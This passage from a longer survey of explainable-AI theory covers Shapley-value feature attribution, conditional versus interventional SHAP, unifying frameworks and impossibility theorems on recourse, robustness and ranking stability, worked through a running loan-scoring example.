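To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the team and let v(S) be the model's expected output given only the features in S. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed this in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these calculations.

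Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Completeness**, or "efficiency" in game theory. The shares add up to the whole. For a model, the attributions add up to the output minus a baseline, which is usually the average output.
- **Symmetry.** Two members who would add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- **Dummy.** A member who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
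- **Additivity.** If a team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two.

Completeness gives a refused applicant a simple check. If his score is 0.5 below average, the attributions must total −0.5, so the bank cannot leave part of the shortfall unexplained. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a model has several outputs, any rule that meets all four conditions must treat each output separately. A bank whose model predicts both the chance of default and the size of the loss therefore could not give one joint attribution for the pair without dropping a condition.

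Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley's result to join six earlier methods. They noticed that all six produce an explanation of the form

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_M z_M

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME finds the φ's by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. The other three methods already relied on Shapley's formula.

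Lundberg and Lee then showed that the Shapley values are the only choice of φ with three properties. The first is completeness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's output. The second is that missing features get no credit. The third is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. A method in this class that departs from the Shapley values must therefore sometimes break the first or third property. Lundberg and Lee also replaced LIME's rule of thumb for weighting the altered copies with weights they derived to make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four features, these weights give a copy that keeps one or three of them twice the weight of a copy that keeps two. Lundberg and Lee called the resulting attributions SHAP values.

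The proof takes the function v as given, but the explanations depend on how v is defined and computed. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output among cases that share the known features. That average is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the features as independent. When features are correlated, the definition and the approximation can give very different answers.

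### The loan model worked both ways

The bank's score is the applicant's income, x1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with neighbourhood wealth, x2. We again assume the relation between them is linear. An applicant at x = (1, 1) is one standard deviation above average on both. Her score is 1 and the average score is 0, so the attributions must add up to 1.

We need v for each of the four subsets of features. To fill in the missing features *conditionally*, we average over applicants who resemble her on the known ones. To fill them in *by intervention*, we fix the known features and draw the missing ones from all applicants, so the missing values no longer depend on the known ones.

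| Known features | v, filled in conditionally | v, filled in by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row because applicants from neighbourhoods as rich as hers have an average income of 0.8, compared with 0 for applicants in general.

There are two orders in which the features can join, and each gets a weight of one half. Filled in conditionally, the attributions are

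φ(income) = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6

φ(neighbourhood) = ½ [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

and filled in by intervention, they are

φ(income) = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1

φ(neighbourhood) = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Both pairs add up to 1 and meet all of Shapley's conditions. Janzing and colleagues pointed out that these conditions apply to v, not to f, so the dummy condition doesn't rule out giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. In the conditional column, v rises from 0 to 0.8 when we learn the neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood is not a dummy in that game.

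In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the game can be set up in so many ways that the uniqueness result is "meaningless". They proposed Baseline Shapley, a version with its own uniqueness theorem, in which a missing feature takes its value from a chosen reference input. The attributions therefore depend on the reference, which plays the same role as van Fraassen's contrast class. Compared with an average applicant, our applicant's income accounts for a difference of 1, but compared with someone at (−1, −1), it accounts for 2. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that the common practice of using zero as the reference value for every feature can mislead, because zero may be an arbitrary code.

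The conditions are also open to question. The conditional attributions would be 1 and 0 if we counted only the order in which income joins first, and 0.2 and 0.8 if we counted only the other order. Any weighting of the two orders satisfies completeness, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) proves for games in general. The paper questions whether the other traditional conditions are good reasons for choosing one rule over another. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, suggests that researchers adopted axioms because they had no correct explanation to compare with.

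Adding conditions doesn't necessarily narrow the choice to one method. Integrated Gradients, a method for smooth functions, adds up each feature's effect along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. Janzing and colleagues note that it and Baseline Shapley both satisfy completeness, linearity and symmetry, and give no credit to unused features, but still differ. For the function a × b², with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to a and ⅔ to b.

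### Methods as ways of removing a feature

A broader unification does not require the summary to be a Shapley value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods all measure what happens when a model loses access to some of its features. Three independent choices determine each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results. These are five of the 26.

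| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it tracks | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Averages over their possible values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| LIME for images | Sets them to default values | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive formula |
| Permutation test | Draws them from the whole dataset | Error over the whole dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
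| L2X | Trains a substitute model that works without them | Departure from the original prediction | The most informative subset |

Because any combination is possible, the framework also describes methods that nobody had tried. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than sixty.

Each choice can change the answer for the loan model. Suppose we remove features conditionally and track the applicant's score. Removing each feature from the full set gives 0.2 for income and 0 for the neighbourhood. Adding each one to the empty set gives 1 and 0.8. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these results, 0.6 and 0.4. If we remove features by intervention instead, all three summaries give 1 and 0. The behaviour we track also matters. Income accounts for the whole score, but if income did not predict repayment, a method that tracked the model's accuracy would show no benefit from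 including it.

Covert and colleagues argued that conditional averaging is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Someone who knows only that our applicant lives in a neighbourhood with a wealth of 1 should expect her score to be 0.8, so the interventional figure of 0 would be a poor guess. This argument is good if v(S) is meant to be a guess about an applicant, but weaker if it is meant to be the result of an experiment on the bank's software.

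### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought together eight methods, including several that use gradients and fall outside the removal framework. In their account, an explanation is a simple function that imitates the model near the input x0. The user chooses a class G of simple functions, a neighbourhood Z from which to draw disturbances ξ of the input, and a loss ℓ that measures the gap between the model f and its imitation g. The explanation is then

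g* = the member of G with the smallest average of ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ), for ξ drawn from Z

All eight methods use linear functions for G and differ only in Z and ℓ. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the input and matches the slopes of f and g. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses a weighted regression, multiplies each feature by 0 or 1 and matches the outputs.

This leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. They define the distance between the model and the class of simple functions as the worst error of the best member:

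d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over all inputs x of the loss between f and g at x)

Let g* be an explanation whose loss is at most ε everywhere in a neighbourhood Z1 of x0. The theorem is that x0 always has another neighbourhood Z2 in which the greatest loss of g* is at least d(f, G). The proof uses the input where g* has its greatest loss, and Z2 is the straight line from x0 to that input. The greatest loss of g* can't be smaller than that of the best function in G, which is d(f, G).

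Suppose the model is f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, the simple functions are straight lines, and the loss is the absolute error. The best line overall is flat at ½, and its largest error is ½, so d(f, G) = ½. Near x0 = 0, a good explanation is the flat line at 0, whose error is at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of x0. If we extend the neighbourhood to x = 1, its error there is 1, which is more than ½.

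The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error rather than the average, and Z2 may include inputs far from any the user cares about. When the model belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem sets no limit. The loan model is linear, so it belongs to G, and the conflict between its two attributions is not caused by the model being too complicated to summarise. Stronger theorems about what explanations cannot do rest on other assumptions.

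Han and colleagues propose that a method should return the model itself when f belongs to G. For a linear model with continuous inputs, SmoothGrad and plain gradients pass this test because they return the model's coefficients. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the input. Suppose a refused applicant's income is −0.5 and the model's coefficient for income is 1. Plain gradients give income 1, which is how much his score would rise for each extra unit of income. KernelSHAP gives it −0.5, which is how much his income contributed to his shortfall. He might reasonably want either number, so failing the test doesn't make KernelSHAP wrong.

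Han and colleagues also tested how methods compare in different neighbourhoods, using models of life expectancy and of home-equity loans. They used each method to rank the features of 100 inputs, then altered the lowest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed, since changing an unimportant feature should make little difference. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Which methods do best in such a test therefore depends largely on how the features are altered.

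*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that popular local explanations allow no conclusions about a model's decision function unless users are also assured that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. So if a bank will not disclose its model, an attribution alone gives an outsider nothing to check.

The three frameworks overlap only partly. DeepLIFT belongs to Lundberg and Lee's class, but Han and colleagues exclude it because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. More recent papers have tried to cover more methods. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) combines game theory with a technique that splits a function into the effects of single features and of their interactions. It covers removal-based and gradient-based methods, for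 one prediction or for the whole model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea from input features to training examples and internal components of a network. It points out that attribution methods for all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. This helps somewhat towards a theory that covers both small models and language models, but these methods share only techniques, which connects them much more loosely than a shared formula would.

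### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think that filling in features conditionally is a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that the bank enters into its software. The bank can enter a different neighbourhood figure without the applicant moving house, and only the inputs cause the output. To find out what an input does, we set it and let the others vary as they normally would, which is how the interventional column works. One advantage is that nobody needs to know how income and neighbourhood affect each other in the world.

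The usual objection is that it tests the model on impossible cases. If a model uses age and years of employment, breaking the link between them can produce a twenty-year-old applicant who has worked for thirty years. No such applicants appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. This does no harm for the loan model, which applies the same formula to every input, but a neural network may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data.

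*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen and colleagues, argues that the right choice between conditional and interventional averaging depends on the application. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper that defended conditional averaging on the grounds of probability. In the loan experiment described earlier, the interventional version worked better for applicants who wanted a lower predicted risk. A second experiment, on scientific discovery, used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The team trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the true 40, because correlated genes that the model had left out also received credit.

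This evidence supports conditional attributions less strongly than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues got similar results by training a different kind of linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and explaining it with interventional attributions. That took seconds, while calculating the conditional attributions took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the world may do better to train a different model than to use a different explanation method.

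Conditional attributions also depend on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from four measurements that did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit and the other features lost some. If the bank explained our applicant's score by income alone, income would get 1. If it also included her neighbourhood, income would get 0.6.

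A third way to fill in missing features is to use the causal relationships among the real characteristics. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does this, and the result depends on what causes the correlation. If living in a rich neighbourhood raises people's incomes, and this explains the whole correlation, the attributions for our applicant are 0.6 and 0.4. If income determines where people live, or some other factor affects both, they are 1 and 0. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls this causal version "interventional", so the word can refer to different interventions in different papers.

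Recent papers disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) describes the interventional version, which it calls "marginal", as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) calls the conditional version standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, fill in features by intervention by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) considers the same function as our loan model and notes that the conditional version credits the unused feature, but still mainly uses that version.

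The conditional version is difficult partly because it requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones. If the bank's records gave a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the neighbourhood's share would fall from 0.4 to 0.35. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two leading software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importances, and develops a method for computing them.

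Other recent critics think that both sides have the wrong v. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews proofs that SHAP values mislead for arbitrarily many models. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let two independent inputs each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, whatever x2 is. When x1 = 0, the output is 2 if x2 = 1 and −2 if x2 = 0. At the input (1, 1) the four values of v are:

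| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 |
| x2 only | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of x1 is ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1.5)] = 0, and that of x2 is ½ [(1.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5. All the credit goes to x2, even though x1 = 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x2. Since the inputs are independent, filling in missing inputs conditionally or by intervention gives the same result.

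*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such results to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes a replacement based on logic. For instance, if v(S) is 1 when the known features guarantee the output and 0 when they don't, then x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. The usual choice does correctly measure how our expectation of the output changes as we learn each input, but few people who ask why they got a particular result want to know that.

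### Which answer serves which asker

The developer needs the interventional answer. Its zero for the neighbourhood correctly tells her that she can delete the input.

The applicant also does better with this answer. Suppose the bank refused a man whose income is −0.5 and whose neighbourhood's wealth is −1. Filling in missing values by intervention gives attributions of −0.5 for income and 0 for the neighbourhood. Filling them in conditionally gives −0.1 and −0.4, so the feature that the model ignores gets four times as much blame as the one it uses. He might wrongly conclude that moving house would help. Even the better attribution doesn't show what would be enough to change the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found in tests that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary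 nor sufficient for changing a model's prediction. The applicant needs a counterfactual: an income half a standard deviation higher would bring him up to the cut-off.

The conditional answer has the advantage of showing the regulator that scores and neighbourhoods are connected, but its 0.4 is a poor measure of that connection. The neighbourhood changes the expected score by 0.8 when we know nothing else and by 0 once we know the income, and 0.4 is the average of the two. The regulator needs both numbers to see that people from richer neighbourhoods get higher scores, and that they do so entirely through their incomes. She can't recover them from the Shapley value, because the averaging that makes it unique combines them into one number.

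The loan officer gets little from either version. Both explain the score, while he wants to know whether similar applicants repaid.

As the four cases show, the frameworks turn a vague disagreement about importance into a specific one about how to fill in a missing feature, which reference to use or how to combine the orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five such choices, traces common failures to them, and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting these choices largely specifies what an attribution explains. However, the checklist gives no guidance on which choices to make, and a bank could complete it honestly and still send the regulator an attribution of zero for the neighbourhood.

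Once we know the purpose of an explanation, the mathematics can strictly limit which methods are suitable. A question about how average scores differ between neighbourhoods requires conditional removal with the neighbourhood as the only known feature, which rules out the Shapley average. But we didn't use the formulas to identify that as the regulator's question. Han and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, where the class G is supposed to contain everything about what people find interpretable. They leave it to user studies to determine what G should contain.

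## Theorems on what no explanation can do at once

Attributions have some faults that no choice of settings can remove. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems of the form "no explanation of this kind can have all of these properties". Each theorem rests on particular assumptions, so these results rule out less than their titles suggest, and they do not rule out a unified theory of interpretability.

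### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether attributions show how a model behaves near a given input. A refused applicant needs this information to tell whether a slightly higher income would raise his score. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

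Take two models with a single feature, and explain their outputs at x = 1 against a baseline of x = 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

The second model, g, rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in each. Yet at the input, f is rising and g is falling. A third model could rise to 1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. A complete method would also give x an attribution of 1 in this model, although small changes to x near the input would not change its output.

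Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to guess whether the output of f or g rises with x near the input. If she answers "rises" with probability p, she is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin with the same bias. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is true much more generally. For any rule that answers such a yes-or-no question from complete and linear attributions,

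(lowest chance of answering "yes" when the answer is yes) + (lowest chance of answering "no" when the answer is no) ≤ 1

where "lowest" means the lowest for any model in the class.

The proof extends the example to many features. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity lets us consider each feature alone. By completeness, a feature's attribution is then its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. We can give the function any shape near the input and change it elsewhere until the average produces the attribution we want. This requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models rich enough to contain the changed functions. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

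The bound describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models of the kind people actually train. On five tabular and three image datasets, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing. The theorem therefore matters in practice for a bank that replaces its formula with a neural network. An attribution of −0.5 for income would still be income's correct share of the applicant's shortfall, but he might not be able to infer from it whether earning more would raise or lower his score.

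The impossibility result does not apply to the bank's present model because that model is linear. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so its total rise from the baseline also gives its slope at the input. The result does not apply to the plain gradient either, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which is by definition the right answer for very small changes. It is less reliable for larger ones. The gradient of g implies that lowering x raises the output, which is true for reductions smaller than two-thirds but false for larger reductions.

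Some newer methods also fall outside the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It starts with functions that are constant inside some region and zero outside it, which are simple enough that we can be confident of the right attribution, and combines them to get attributions for other models. An applicant could no longer check that his attributions add up to his shortfall. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring the internal parts of a language model, satisfies neither completeness nor linearity. It uses the scores only to rank the parts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and their sum cannot be tied to the output. We would need separate evidence that either method answers local questions well, because falling outside the theorem does not show this.

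Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy of defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on chosen inputs. To find out whether half a unit more income would raise the applicant's score, the bank can enter the higher income and look at the result. A question about a whole region of inputs takes more evaluations, and their guarantee for this approach can require about 20,000. These take little computation with a scoring formula, but a lot with a large language model. This approach also requires access to the model, which the applicant does not have.

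### Recourse and similar treatment

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that giving each person a correct answer can conflict with giving similar people similar answers. Querying the model can achieve the first without the second. Their main example is a website that checks whether a profile picture has enough contrast between the person and the background. Van Erven had applied for a Dutch railways transport card and could not work out why the system rejected his photograph.

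They treat an attribution as a direction in which to move. Let δ be the furthest a person can move from her present input x, and let T(x) be the set of inputs within her reach that would give her a good enough result. A method provides recourse if, whenever T(x) is not empty, its attribution φ(x) satisfies

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This standard is lenient because the arrow can have any length and point to any workable alternative, and the standard doesn't apply to people who cannot improve their result. The other requirement is robustness, which here means that φ is continuous, so the explanation never jumps when the input changes slightly.

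To see the conflict, let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. The website accepts a picture if x is at least 1 or at most −1, and the user can change x by no more than 1.2.

| x | Distance down to −1 | Distance up to 1 | What the attribution must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5, out of reach | Negative |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Negative or positive |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Negative or positive |
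| 0.5 | 1.5, out of reach | 0.5 | Positive |

A user can get her picture accepted by moving in either direction only if x is between −0.2 and 0.2. Below that range the attribution must be negative, and above it positive, so a continuous attribution must equal zero somewhere inside the range. But an attribution of zero gives the user no direction, even though either one would work. So no attribution for this model can be continuous and always provide recourse.

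The general proof applies the same argument to a similar function placed along a line through the input space. It makes three mild assumptions: what the person wants depends only on the model's output before and after the change, some change of output would satisfy her, and the input space contains a line segment longer than δ. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that for any such goal there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The result also applies to counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the suggested input and the present one is itself an attribution.

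This theorem covers methods that the previous one does not. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For the model x², it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0 and so indicates no direction, even though moving either way would raise the output. Integrated Gradients can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a person wants to lower the output of e^(−x²), which peaks at x = 0, and the method uses the peak as its baseline. The attribution is negative everywhere else, so it points someone well to the right of the peak back towards it, where the output is higher.

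Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on rejected profile pictures that the user could have fixed by darkening the background. Some of the methods suggested this fix for one picture, but for another, every method gave all the pixels the same value. Changing the picture according to those values would alter the person and the background equally and leave the contrast unchanged.

The theorem concerns only some models. If the user could change x by only 0.8, nobody with x between −0.2 and 0.2 could get a picture accepted, so the attribution could pass through zero there without depriving anyone of useful guidance. For users who can change just one feature, Fokkema and colleagues worked out exactly which models allow both properties. Roughly, they are the models where each user who has recourse can be assigned one workable direction so that groups with different directions do not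 touch.

A simpler sufficient condition is that the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as her own input changes. The loan model meets the condition because the bank accepts everyone with an income above the cut-off. But adding a squared term to a linear model can break it, so a bank with a more flexible model probably won't meet it.

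Changing the form of the explanation can also help. A website could tell a user at x = −0.1 that she can lower x by 0.9 or raise it by 1.1, and these two numbers change smoothly with x. It could also describe the picture by its contrast and advise every user to increase it, though users would then have to work out how.

If neither is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before robustness, since the purpose of such explanations is to help people change the outcome. In the picture example, losing robustness seems to do little harm. A user at −0.01 would be told to lower x by 0.99, and a user at 0.01 to raise it by 0.99. They get opposite advice, but each has an equally easy way to succeed. The loss would matter more if one direction were much harder to follow for reasons that the distance does not capture. It could also affect many people, because although inputs with two equally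 near solutions may be rare in the mathematical sense, many users can be close to one.

### Rankings that survive retraining

Both of these theorems take the model as fixed, but banks retrain their models. Suppose a bank predicts repayment from two equally accurate and strongly correlated measurements of each applicant's income, one from tax returns and the other from bank statements. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on the tax returns, and another run with a different random seed might produce one that relies mostly on the bank statements. The two models would predict about equally well.

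Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that we might want from a ranking of features by importance. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the order of the attributions in the model it explains. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to an output. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if training can produce two models that put some pair of features in opposite orders.

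A complete ranking must put one of the two measurements first, say the tax returns. If the ranking is also stable, it must put the tax returns first for every model. But a faithful ranking must put the statements first for the model that relies mostly on them, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

Caraker and colleagues argue that this situation is unavoidable when two correlated features play the same role. Swapping the features in a model gives another model that predicts just as well, with the two attributions exchanged. If training favors neither feature, each is equally likely to rank higher. Caraker and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof of one step, that the two attributions are almost never exactly equal. The four-line theorem does not need that step, because it assumes that both rankings occur.

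The manuscript is by three independent researchers, and its title page, dated May 2026, names no journal or conference. The main reason to trust its results is a formal proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Caraker and colleagues report that Lean verified 305 theorems and lemmas, and that translating them exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier set of assumptions. The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. The check shows that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that the premises describe real models or that the surrounding text is right. For example, the text describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

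The quantitative claims need more caution, because they depend on further assumptions about how training works. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, the predicted ratio between the attributions of the favoured feature and its correlated partner is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this gives 5.26. In the authors' own simulations, the corresponding ratio in how often the trees used each feature was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. They accept that the formula predicts only an order of magnitude.

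Caraker and colleagues provide better evidence that unstable rankings are common. They found such rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Their example is a lender that must name the main reason for refusing a loan. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, retraining the same kind of model on the same data can change the reason from one to the other.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions from about 25 separately trained models. Features that play the same role then tie, so the ranking gives up completeness in return for stability. In one simulation, the order of correlated pairs differed between single models 16 to 19 per cent of the time, and between averages 3 to 4 per cent of the time. Averaging suits someone who wants to know what models trained on the data generally rely on, but it is less suitable for an applicant whom one particular model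 refused. If that model relied almost entirely on his tax return, a tie between the two measurements would misdescribe his case. For debugging a deployed model, the researchers recommend reporting its own attributions with a warning that they are unstable.

The conflict also disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure favours one feature by design. The paper's classification does not cover explanations that report a range or a probability instead of a definite order. Rankings can also become stable when one feature has a much larger effect on the outcome than the other. It is unclear how much larger the effect needs to be, because with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects, the order flips 48 per cent of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

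### Unsuitable methods and incompatible demands

The result of Bilodeau and colleagues limits one type of method, complete and linear attributions. An applicant cannot rely on them to predict how his score will respond to a change, but a developer can still use them to see how an output differs from the average. The bank can therefore give the developer an attribution and query the model for the applicant, but it cannot rely on the same numbers for both.

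Similarly, Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations, give importance to the suppressor variables from the first section. These methods are therefore unsuitable for identifying inputs associated with the target, though they may still suit other purposes.

Fokkema and colleagues proved that two demands on an explanation can be incompatible. Suppose an applicant wants advice that would change the bank's decision, and a regulator wants similar applicants to get similar advice. For some models, no attribution can satisfy both. Giving the regulator a separate explanation would not help, because her demand concerns what the bank tells applicants. One of them has to give up their demand, unless the bank changes its model or offers applicants a list of options instead of a single direction.

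The theorem about rankings can be of either kind. A developer debugging the deployed model wants a ranking that is faithful to it, while a regulator approving the training procedure may want one that does not depend on the random seed. If the bank can give each of them a separate, clearly labelled ranking, both get what they want, and the theorem only rules out a single ranking for everyone. But their demands conflict if the bank has to publish one ranking that orders every pair.

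What a theory has to do therefore depends on whether giving each stakeholder a separate explanation would remove the problem. If it would, the theory has to match methods to questions, which is the second of the six requirements. If not, it has to say what to do when several people need answers at once, which is the sixth.

### Theories that include their own limits

Neither kind of theorem rules out a unified theory, because a unified theory is also supposed to specify when no good explanation exists. A proof that no attribution can meet two demands for a certain class of models is part of such a theory. Caraker and colleagues compare their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which showed that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Economists responded by studying which conditions to relax and what would be lost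 with each choice, rather than concluding that a general theory of voting was impossible.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly works out which of nine conditions on counterfactual explanations are compatible. A method can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility together, but only if it satisfies none of the other six. A method that doesn't satisfy Feasibility can satisfy up to six of the nine. Someone who knows which conditions matter for a purpose can use such results to check whether any method could meet them before trying to build one.

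A trade-off can also take the form of an inequality. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all be true: the environment is complex, the model performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They measure complexity by C(Y | X), the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer Y from the question X. Performance is measured by the model's surprise at the right answer, in bits. Apart from small terms,

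average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average of C(Y | X)

Intuitively, anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the probability the model gives each answer. To identify the right answer, they then need only as many extra bits as its surprisal under the model. Together, the explanation and the extra bits form a program for producing the answer, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If the shortest program averages 1,000 bits and the surprisal averages 200, the explanation needs at least about 800 bits.

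Suzuki and Wang assume only that people cannot understand an explanation that is too long, so they did not have to define what people can understand. They conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

However, the inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the example, 800 bits is only about a hundred characters of text. The shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer itself, so the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than a typical output. That is about a page for a chatbot that writes one-page answers, and a single bit for the bank, where the outcome is whether the applicant repaid. The inequality is stronger for systems with very long or detailed outputs. A completely faithful explanation of a chatbot may well be far too long to read,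 but this inequality does not prove it.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) also uses program length to derive bounds on an explanation's error in terms of its complexity. It concludes that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. Like Suzuki and Wang's quadrilemma, the result does not determine which requirement to relax.

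Karimi argues that the choice depends on the task. An audit may need robust explanations, while someone debugging a model interactively may care more about speed. A theory could take such priorities as inputs and derive what is achievable from the theorems. That would be enough if each explanation had one purpose, but an applicant who needs recourse and a regulator who demands consistency can have conflicting priorities for the same explanation. Fokkema and colleagues favour the applicant for a sensible reason that does not come from their theorem.

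## Theories that take the user as a parameter

If the quality of an explanation depends on who asks, a general theory has to take the asker as an input. Watson and Floridi's explanation game, from 2021, is an early formal attempt at such a theory. An inquirer questions a model's prediction over several rounds and compares candidate explanations by their accuracy, simplicity and relevance to what the inquirer wants to know. An explanation is discarded if another is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. For a refused loan applicant, "your income is below average" and a full account of the scoring formula might both remain, the first because it is simpler and the second because it is more accurate.

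Watson and Floridi's game ranks explanations but doesn't provide a method for building a model that people can understand. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the game and of most other foundational work. It is the second of three papers by overlapping teams, all led by Pietro Barbiero, that together are the most developed attempt to derive interpretable models from a description of the user.

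### Predicting a model in one's own terms

The first paper, from 2025, represents the user as a function h, which is how the user would reason, and adds a translation τ from the model's terms into the user's. A model m is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

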